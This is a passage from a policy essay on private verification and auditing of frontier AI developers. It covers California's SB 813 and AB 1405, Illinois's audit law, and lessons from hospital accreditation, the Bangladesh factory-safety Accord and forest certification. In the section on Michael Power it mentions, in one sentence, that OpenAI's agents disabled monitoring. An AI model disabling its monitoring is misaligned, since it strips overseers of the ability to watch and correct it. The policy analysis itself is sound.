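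Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. The fifth step is meant to prevent this, but it works only if bad outcomes happen often enough to compare regulators. Minor car crashes do, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to show whether a regulator's good record was due to strict standards or luck.

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, used game theory to model such a market and found another difficulty. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to the level of scrutiny, and regulators have little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommended paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The government would still need some inspectors of its own to find out what the regulators missed.

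### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, began as a partial version of this scheme. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much of the scheme survived.

| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2025 version | Attorney general | The verifier, in a plan the attorney general must approve | A defence against injury and damage claims |
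| Later in 2025 | Attorney general | As before | Courts presume it took reasonable care |
| Before June 2026 | A state commission | The verifier, which must state a definition and targets | None |
| June 2026 | A state commission | The commission, in published standards | None |
| Final law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody has to | The audit counts as relevant evidence |

In 2025 the bill called the verifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations. They would have certified AI models after examining how developers handled risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the first version, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a verifier had certified the model. The next version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

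Developers whose models are likely to cause harm gain the most from this kind of certificate, so they have a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. The bill's main protection was that the attorney general could revoke a verifier's designation, including when a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The version before June 2026 dropped the protection from liability and resembled regulatory markets most closely in its attention to results. Each private verifier applying for approval had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurable indicators and set a target for each. Clark and Hadfield, however, wanted the government to define the acceptable level of risk. The commission could accept or reject an applicant's plan but could not modify it.

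The June version of the bill had the commission write the standards itself. Its seven members would have been representatives of a large AI business, a small AI business, civil society, and workers, along with an academic AI safety researcher, someone from the accountancy profession, and the attorney general. They would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for developers that did substantially better.

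The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not know enough about AI in healthcare, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed out that established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts. Another trade group, TechNet, warned of conflicting rules in different states, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber was right about the technical work, but working groups could have done most of it while the commission decided how much safety to require. Later amendments kept the working groups and removed the commission.

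### Who writes the criteria now

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for becoming an independent verification organisation. The agency writes the criteria for judging verifiers and can suspend or end their designation. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge AI systems.

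The agency must review existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must also convene working groups on standards, including engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations would have had guaranteed seats on the commission, but the agency only has to consult them "as appropriate".

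The law does not require anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The agency could ask applicants to state a target level of risk, as the earlier version did.

Legislators also loosened the rules on independence. In the last round of amendments, they removed a ban on verifiers having any "financial" dependence on the party they assess, but kept the ban on operational and management dependence. A verifier can charge a developer market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but a developer that dislikes its report can still hire a different verifier the next year.

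Audits under the law are voluntary, so developers don't need a verifier's approval to release a model. A developer can cite an audit in court as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law's main practical effect may be to create a credential that developers could use, for example, to choose the external auditor that the White House accord requires.

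### Registered auditors in California, compulsory audits in Illinois

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a broader group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without joining a state registry. The law defines covered audits as those of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors cannot review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also cannot assign to an audit anyone who worked on its subject for that company in the previous twelve months. Their reports must list anything they could not examine.

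Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could therefore influence how auditors apply California law, even though no California official would have approved its standards. Licensed accountants satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules by following those of their own profession.

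An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened the registry in 2027. In 2025 the agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The registry may get little use at first. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that several Californian bills, including an early version of SB 53, had proposed compulsory AI audits, but that none had become law with that requirement. Business groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". They were right about that, but the profession will probably grow slowly without guaranteed customers.

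Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement guarantees private verifiers some customers. It starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, SB 315.

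The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit by someone with demonstrated competence, but the state does not license or approve auditors. California does approve assessors, though hiring one is voluntary. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted safety documents. For security reasons, the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

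The auditor checks whether each developer complies with the relevant section of the law, which includes a duty to follow its own safety framework. As under California's SB 53, a vaguer framework is easier to comply with. The law firm Akerman compared the law to securities regulation because it requires disclosure without giving the state power to decide which models are good or bad. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before the developer has to stop.

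Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A bad audit report therefore has no automatic effect on a model's release.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, which the Illinois law doesn't require. According to the Assembly committee's account, the center could refer problems to the US attorney general and discipline verifiers.

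### What a frontier AI audit would involve

Neither state's law describes in detail what a good audit looks like. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest description so far. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the first of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. The second level requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements, and covers the company as a whole. Auditors assume even less at the third level, and at the fourth they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the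 most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

Suppose a company claims that its staff review every alert about dangerous behaviour by its models. At the first level, an auditor might examine the alert system that the company demonstrates. At the second level, the auditor could also interview the reviewers and read internal records. To reach the fourth level, the auditor would have to be sure that the company was not running another copy of the model without alerts.

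Verifiers' access should increase with the level of assurance. It could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI have been promised access that looks closer to the second level than the first, though each examines only part of the company.

Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. For now, these standards largely overlap, because state laws mostly enforce developers' own policies and much of the best practice comes from the same companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics, not just confirm results on tests the company selected. That would give auditors more influence over how to measure safety, but not over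 what level is good enough.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that assess AI developers, and one works at Fathom, so they have an interest in wider auditing. The proposal would nevertheless supervise auditors more tightly than any of the three state laws.

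### Private accreditation of American hospitals

The United States has relied on private verifiers for hospitals since Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, in 1965. A hospital must meet Medicare's health and safety conditions to receive Medicare payments. It can have state inspectors check this or pay a private accreditor approved by the federal government. Medicare then treats the accredited hospital as meeting its conditions.

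The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, which associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951. The 1965 Medicare law named the commission and generally barred the government from demanding more of hospitals than the commission did. Congress removed that limit in 1972 and later ended the commission's guaranteed status. Since 2010 the commission has had to apply periodically for federal approval, as its competitors do. An accreditor's standards must now be at least as strict as Medicare's. This arrangement is close to a regulatory market, because the government sets the minimum and hospitals choose who inspects them.

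Hospitals pay the commission annual fees and inspection charges, and an affiliate sells them advice on meeting the commission's standards. Associations including the American Hospital Association and the American Medical Association have traditionally appointed most of its board, which also has public members. In 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014, and that the commission had withdrawn accreditation from fewer than 1 per cent of them. Withdrawal can close a hospital, so a low rate does not prove that the commission was too lenient.

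Medicare checks accreditors more directly by sending state inspectors to some hospitals soon after an accreditor's visit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 500 of these repeat inspections from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had found none in 123 of those 157, or 78 per cent. Some problems may have arisen between the visits, and two teams can reasonably disagree, but these reasons do not easily explain so large a gap. The commission changed its inspection process in 2004, so the figure does not describe its current work.

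### What accreditation did for patients

In a 2018 BMJ study, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 American hospitals accredited by private organisations with 1,063 inspected by state agencies. They used patient surveys and the outcomes of more than four million Medicare patients who had one of 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery.

| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
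| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patient experience, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that private accreditation of hospitals was not associated with lower mortality and was only slightly associated with fewer readmissions. Patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher than accredited ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had no better results than those accredited by other private organizations.

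The Joint Commission disputed the conclusion, pointing out that accredited hospitals did have lower mortality among medical patients. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter if accreditation caused it. But it did not pass the strict statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. State-inspected hospitals also tend to be smaller and more rural, and adjusting for such differences is never perfect.

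Both groups had inspectors, so the study cannot show what would happen without any. It suggests that private inspectors can do about as well as public ones when both check against the same government minimum. That is mildly encouraging for AI, although no state has yet set such a minimum for frontier models. Even data on four million patients did not settle whether accreditation saves lives, which shows how hard it is to judge verifiers by outcomes. A government comparing the verifiers of a few AI developers would have far less data.

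Inspections seem to affect patient care. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied nearly 2,000 unannounced Joint Commission visits between 2008 and 2012. Among patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but its timing suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were watching and then returned to normal. An annual AI audit could have a similarly brief effect.

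### Auditing what is easy to audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, explained in general terms how inspection becomes disconnected from results. Auditors often cannot judge complicated work directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to check, with written procedures, responsible officers and complete records. An audit may then confirm only that an organisation has a process for checking itself. People usually ask for more auditing when something goes wrong.

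Power relied mainly on British examples from the 1980s and 1990s and did not measure how much harm the drift caused. Controls can also matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring, for instance, and an auditor who tested it might have discovered that they could. Power's argument is strongest where nobody can compare the controls with results, which is often the case for catastrophic risks from AI.

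While it was still a bill, SB 813 moved in the direction he described. A late version defined a covered audit as one that checks whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines it as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems". Designated verifiers must still know how to assess the risks of an AI system itself, but they do not have to do so for any particular developer.

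Some provisions in the three laws would slow the drift. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose gaps in their evidence, which makes it harder to present a narrow audit as a thorough one. In Illinois, auditors can read internal documents, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Officials could use those reports to check whether developers with clean audits keep having incidents, but the public cannot make this comparison because the state's annual summary will be anonymous.

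All three of these laws let developers choose and pay their assessors, and none requires the state to repeat a sample of audits, as Medicare does with hospital inspections. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that both matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private firms to audit their pollution each year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher.

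The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors partly for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment cannot show which one had the largest effect.

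Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke against a legal limit, but AI auditors cannot yet make a comparable measurement. Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors could be a bigger problem in AI because there are so few clients. If eight developers shared four auditors equally, an auditor that lost one client would lose half its business. California's agency can set further independence standards for registered auditors, so it could probably make developers change auditors every few years without a new law. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would probably require new legislation.

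## Factory safety in Bangladesh and forest certification

A common fund can pay for inspectors without new legislation. In 2013 clothing brands created one by contract to make garment factories in Bangladesh safer, and trade unions had an equal say in how to use it. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, gives formal votes to environmental and social groups as well as to companies. In both cases, groups with different criteria had to agree on a single standard, and researchers have studied the results.

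### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before. Other tenants kept their staff away, but garment workers had to go back in. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that commercial auditors had checked two of the factories in the building against a code run by the business association amfori. Such audits did not assess whether the building was structurally sound.

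Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined. Several American retailers refused to join because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration clause (Boudreau 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). In July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target.

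Brands and unions held equal numbers of seats on the Accord's steering committee, up to three each, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Factory owners had no seat, though they could send representatives to an advisory board. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), the system worked as follows:

1. The committee appoints a chief safety inspector who does not work for any brand, union or factory. It cannot interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
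2. Within two weeks of an inspection, the inspector gives the report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands. The public can read it within six weeks.
3. Brands require the factory to make repairs by fixed dates and to keep paying its workers for up to six months if it has to close.
4. If a factory refuses, the brands that use it must warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
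5. If a brand breaks its own promises, a union can complain to the committee and then go to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

Each brand contributed to the running costs in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The inspectors therefore did not depend on fees from the factories they inspected, unlike the accreditors that Medicare uses, which depend on fees from the hospitals they inspect.

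In 2016 the two global union federations took two brands to arbitration, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

### How the Alliance differed

Four brand representatives, three outside experts and an independent chair ran the Alliance. The president of the factory owners' association also had a seat until July 2015. Unions could only advise, through a labour committee. Members were legally required to pay fees of up to $1 million a year each, but no union could take them to arbitration for neglecting a dangerous factory.

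The Accord and the Alliance had nearly identical technical standards. Many factories supplied members of both and could not follow two sets of rules, so the two bodies agreed on common structural, fire and electrical requirements that drew on Bangladesh's national building code. They also recognised each other's inspections at shared factories, and both published their reports. The unions' votes therefore did not produce a stricter rule on, for example, how much weight a column must bear.

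The Accord and the Alliance differed more in what workers could do to protect themselves. Under the Accord, workers could refuse to enter a building if they had reasonable justification to think it unsafe. The Alliance at first had no rule against punishing workers who raised concerns. It added one at its labour committee's request, but the rule covered only workers who believed they faced an imminent and serious danger to their lives. That difference could have mattered at Rana Plaza, where people could see cracks but did not know when the building would fall.

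### Similar repair rates

NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) set the two bodies' figures from early 2017 side by side:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories inspected | More than 1,600 | 744 |
| Safety problems fixed | 75% | 75% |
| Factories behind schedule | 94% | 35% |
| Factories cut off | 60 | 145 |
| Worker safety committees | 330 factories | 140 factories |

The equal repair rates are surprising if one expects binding duties and union votes to speed up repairs. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) attributes the sweeping improvement in building safety partly to the real power that the Accord gave workers' representatives. The equal rates do not contradict this, but they show that a body run by brands could report a similar rate.

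NYU Stern warned that the two bodies collected their data differently. The Accord's 75 per cent, for example, included repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. The figures also leave out factories that the bodies had dropped. The Alliance had cut off about one in five of the factories it had inspected, and the Accord fewer than one in 25. If 80 factories have fixed 85 per cent of their problems and 20 have fixed 30 per cent, the average repair rate is 74 per cent. Expelling the worst 20 would raise it to 85 per cent, even if no factory made any more repairs.

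The factories also differed in size. Those supplying the Alliance's members averaged about 1,800 workers and those in the Accord about 1,300, and larger factories can usually afford repairs more easily. Brands chose which body to join, so factories were not randomly assigned. The two bodies also influenced each other. Students in the United States protested against the Alliance for excluding workers, and journalists compared it with the Accord, so its members had a strong reason to keep up. Without the Accord, the Alliance might have asked for much less.

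Later figures are even harder to compare because their dates differ. In October 2017 the Accord had completed about 80 per cent of repairs, but only 120 of its 1,699 factories had finished everything inspectors first asked for, Just Style reported. In its final report in November 2018, the Alliance claimed that 93 per cent of repairs were complete and 428 factories had finished, according to The Financial Express (2018), a Dhaka newspaper. The Accord had a year less to reach its figure and far more factories to repair.

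Both programmes probably made workers safer. Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander wrote in LSE Blogs that they interviewed 152 factory managers and surveyed 1,500 workers in their homes. In factories covered by either programme, 96 per cent of workers felt safe and 90 per cent said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe. Feeling safe is weak evidence that a building is structurally sound, but workers at Rana Plaza had lacked the right to refuse.

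Deaths fell as well. A campaigner at the Clean Clothes Campaign told Devex that factory fires had killed 414 garment workers between 2006 and 2009, about 100 a year. She said safety failures had killed about 40 in the five years after Rana Plaza. Her organisation had signed the Accord as a witness, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of accident. Because disasters are rare, a few years without one would not prove much. The repairs are better evidence of improved safety, because engineers already know that unlocked exits help people escape fires.

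### Who paid for the repairs

A typical factory needed $250,000 to $350,000 of repairs. The Accord required brands to negotiate prices that made repairs affordable, and suggested loans or joint investment as alternatives. But NYU Stern found that neither the Accord nor the Alliance firmly obliged brands to pay for the repairs that inspectors identified.

None of the 152 managers in the LSE research reported receiving a loan or other help. The managers also said that brands were paying them less for clothes even as their costs rose. Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign challenged the finding in a comment on the article, pointing out that brands and factories had agreed 1,645 written finance plans under the Accord by October 2018, and that factories had made only 127 requests for help. Alexander replied that some factories had not wanted to complain officially about their buyers,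 and that others found the loans too expensive or could not produce the paperwork. If she is right, the official record understated the problem because factories depended on the brands they would have had to complain about.

Factory owners thus paid most of the cost of a standard they had no vote on. This is defensible, because they had put workers in danger and had strong reasons to weaken the standard. But they were also influential in Bangladesh, and their resentment later helped undermine the Accord.

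### A randomised trial of safety committees

Comparing the Accord with the Alliance cannot show what effect giving workers a voice has, but Boudreau tested part of this question directly. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Few factories complied, and the government did little to enforce the law.

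Boudreau worked with the Alliance to randomly assign 84 factories, with nearly 92,000 workers, to enter its programme for enforcing the law either immediately (41 factories) or after the study ended (43 factories). The Alliance trained two workers and two managers for two days at each factory in the first group. Each factory's committee then drew up a plan for carrying out its legal duties, such as holding regular meetings and assessing risks. For six months the Alliance checked, partly through visits, that the committee was carrying out these duties. A factory that repeatedly failed to provide evidence risked losing all 29 brands as customers.

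Researchers visited every factory three times over about ten months. By the second visit, after three or four months of the programme, they found:

- Compliance with the law had improved by 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the factories' scores spread.
- Scores on an index of safety conditions and awareness had risen by 0.16 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average factory from the 50th to the 56th percentile.
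- The share of workers seeking treatment at factory clinics had fallen by 15 to 16 per cent in the 62 factories with usable records.
- Injuries in the factories' official registers had risen slightly, because workers reported more minor ones.

Workers with a stronger voice may have fewer injuries but report a larger share of them, which could explain why the last two results point in opposite directions. A regulator that ranks organisations by the number of incidents they report could therefore punish the most honest ones. The same risk applies to the incident reports that American states now require from AI developers.

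The improvements did not measurably reduce wages, employment or productivity. Four or five months later, compliance was still better, but the gain in safety was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Well-managed factories improved most, while badly managed ones did not improve and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Outside enforcement therefore seems to work best where managers can respond to it.

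Nobody died at any of the 84 factories during the study, so it provides no evidence about fires or collapses. It compared weakly and strongly enforced committees within the Alliance's system and did not test the effect of union votes in the governing body, which only the Accord had. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

### The Accord in Bangladesh after 2018

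Brands and unions renewed the Accord when its five years ran out in 2018, but the government and the factory owners' association wanted it to leave Bangladesh. The High Court threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office. In 2019 the owners' association agreed to let the Accord continue for a 281-day transition period, according to Just Style.

It was not obvious that state inspectors could replace the Accord. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published findings that all 745 factories in the government's programme still had high-risk hazards that inspectors had identified three to five years earlier. The Accord had dropped 114 factories as critically unsafe, and half of them were still open under the government programme. Factories in the government programme may have been smaller and poorer to begin with, and their owners also did not face losing every large Western customer.

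In June 2020 the new RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on its board, so the owners gained votes and the unions' share fell from a half to a third. The brands' promises remained binding under a separate international agreement, which they and the unions signed in 2021 and later extended to Pakistan. International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024) still covered inspections, training and complaints at Bangladeshi factories as of September 2024. The new arrangement gives the owners a reason to cooperate, but brands and owners can now outvote the unions if they agree to relax a requirement.

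### Three chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. The council writes rules for managing forests, and companies that follow them can put its label on wood and paper. It has more than 1,000 individual and organisational members, including indigenous peoples, according to FSC's *Governance*.

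Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) join an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber holds a third of the votes regardless of its size, so timber companies cannot gain influence by signing up more companies. The FSC also divides each chamber's votes equally between members from the global North and South. The members' assembly, which meets every three years, is the highest decision-making body.

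A motion must win more than half the votes in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes, as FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* sets out. Three invented votes show why both requirements matter:

| Economic | Social | Environmental | All votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 100% | 100% | 83% | Fails |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails |
| 51% | 75% | 80% | 69% | Passes |

No two chambers can impose a rule on the third. This protects environmental groups from a deal between companies and unions, but it also lets half of the economic chamber block a stricter standard that everyone else wants. The South has less protection than the chambers because a motion can pass without a majority of southern votes. If every northern member voted in favour and turnout were equal, a motion could pass with two-thirds of the South against it.

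The system requires the chambers to agree on one text. This answers one objection to judging an organisation by several constituencies' criteria, which is that nobody can turn their separate verdicts into a decision. But the chambers can agree by choosing vague words or postponing the hardest questions, so agreement alone does not make the standard a good one.

### Whether certification protects forests

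The better studies of forest certification match certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compare how deforestation changes in each group over time. Simply comparing deforestation inside and outside certified forests would be misleading, because companies that seek certification may already manage their land better or own remote forest that nobody wants to clear.

Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter used detailed records of individual forests in Mexico and, in a 2018 paper, reported no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak found more favourable results in a 2015 study of Indonesian Borneo. Certification reduced deforestation around villages by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and villagers had fewer respiratory infections. But certified areas had more small gaps in the forest,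 and the researchers found no significant effect on fires.

Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin studied three schemes in Chile, including the FSC, that tried to stop companies replacing natural forest with plantations. Forest clearing on participating properties was 2 to 23 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, depending on the scheme. Schemes in which companies and environmentalists collaborated reduced clearing more than the more confrontational ones. The companies that joined in Chile controlled the land and cleared it themselves, whereas in many tropical forests farmers do the clearing, and a logging company's certificate has little effect on them.

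The FSC's standard also covers workers' rights, wildlife and the way companies log, so deforestation is an incomplete test of it. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Joeri Zwerts and colleagues used camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras photographed mammals, especially large ones, more often in certified concessions than in uncertified ones. Certified companies had closed old logging roads and controlled hunting, which satellite pictures of tree cover would not necessarily show. Certification seems to help in some places and on some outcomes, but the evidence does not support treating the label as proof that a forest is safe.

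The FSC leaves forest inspections to approved certifiers. Companies choose a certifier and pay its fees, and certifiers compete for their business. A separate organisation, Assurance Services International, checks the certifiers and can suspend them. This helps, but a certifier that refuses a certificate may still lose a client. In 2020 the investigative group Earthsight reported that auditors had failed to stop illegal felling by FSC-certified state forestry enterprises in Ukraine, and that some of the wood had reached suppliers of IKEA.

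A dissatisfied company can also switch to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, a rival label that European forest owners started in 1999. It covers a larger area than the FSC. Environmental groups can leave too. Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought the FSC no longer protected forests consistently. The equal weighting of the chambers only works as long as all three have members who think staying is worthwhile.

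### A review of forty initiatives

The FSC is one of 40 schemes in MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), the widest review of standards written jointly by companies, campaign groups and sometimes governments. The other schemes cover areas including palm oil, toys, diamonds and private security firms. The review came out of a decade of work that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Researchers analysed more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' procedures, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings.

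Companies and civil society groups both sat on nearly all governing boards whose membership was public. Only 13 per cent of these boards included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or villagers living near a mine, and these people held a majority on none of them. Campaign groups were supposed to balance the companies, but they had less money and time, disagreed among themselves, and usually needed the companies' consent to change anything important.

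Monitoring was weak too. Most schemes did not require unannounced inspections, and only half of those that monitored their members published the reports online. Almost a third had no procedure for victims to complain to the scheme. In the previous five years, five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect.

MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect human rights. It considered the schemes useful for learning and building trust, but wanted governments to regulate companies directly. It also preferred agreements that workers design and can legally enforce. The Accord, which is not one of the 40 schemes, comes much closer to that model.

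The review's strongest evidence is about how the schemes are designed, and it shows that most of them left out the people at risk. But a badly designed scheme might still do some good, and a lack of evidence that the schemes worked does not prove they had no effect. MSI Integrity called outside research on farm and forestry schemes mixed and inconclusive. The review's conclusion also suited MSI Integrity, which was turning to a campaign for companies owned or run by workers and communities when it published the review.

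Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or govern four of the schemes, replied on the website of Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. Their founders had meant them to supplement, not replace, governments that would not or could not act. Freeman added that it is especially hard to prove that a scheme prevented an abuse. He also accepted some of the criticism. The Fair Labor Association, for example, had suffered from having no trade unions on its board. The Global Network Initiative, which he co-founded to protect internet users' privacy and freedom of expression from governments, covered only how companies responded to government demands, not how they used customers' data themselves.

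He persuasively rebuts the charge that the schemes are useless, but he concedes most of MSI Integrity's main point. If a scheme is only a starting point, governments should not accept membership as proof that a company behaves well.

### What separated success from failure

| | Accord | Alliance | FSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for people at risk | Half the seats, through unions | None | A share, through the social chamber |
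| Duties on companies | Binding arbitration against brands | Mainly fees | Loss of the certificate |
| Who paid inspectors | Brands, through a common fund | Mostly brands | The company under inspection |
| Results that outsiders could check | Repairs to each factory | Repairs to each factory | Tree cover, but other effects less easily |
| Buyers' leverage | Very strong | Very strong | Varies by market |

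Buyers' leverage was probably the main reason factories made repairs. The Accord and the Alliance both had this leverage, and both got about three-quarters of the problems fixed within four years. Factory managers told the LSE researchers that they had no choice but to comply, because they could hardly export to Europe or the United States without the two bodies' approval. A logging company that sells locally, or that can switch to another certification label, is under much less pressure.

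Buyers can use their leverage best when they know what to demand. An engineer can measure a crack, prescribe a steel support and return to check whether the factory has installed it. In Bangladesh, independent inspectors and published reports made it hard for factory owners to pretend they had made repairs. Brands could act on a missing fire door before a fire occurred.

Enforceable duties mattered more for reluctant companies than for willing ones. The Alliance's members repaired factories without the threat of arbitration, though they knew people would compare them with the Accord. The brand that settled for $2.3 million apparently needed stronger pressure than that comparison. Other voluntary schemes may not have a stricter rival to push their members to comply.

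The evidence that giving people at risk a vote improves safety is weaker than supporters of the Accord suggest. The unions' votes did not produce stricter building rules or a higher repair rate. They helped workers win a stronger right to refuse dangerous work and created a party with the standing and motive to take a brand to arbitration. Unions could do this because garment workers have a common employer and organisations that can speak for them, although only a small minority of Bangladeshi factories had a union. People exposed to a catastrophe caused by an AI model may live anywhere and have nobody to represent them on a committee.

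Frontier AI developers also have no customers with as much power over them as Western brands had over a factory in Dhaka. A government that controls access to a large market comes closer to having that power, because a developer that fails to meet its conditions can lose every customer there at once.

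## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model there, wherever the developer is based. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write a code of practice to fill in the detail. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment, and the process involved more constituencies than any earlier attempt to write safety criteria for AI developers.

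### Four duties and no numbers

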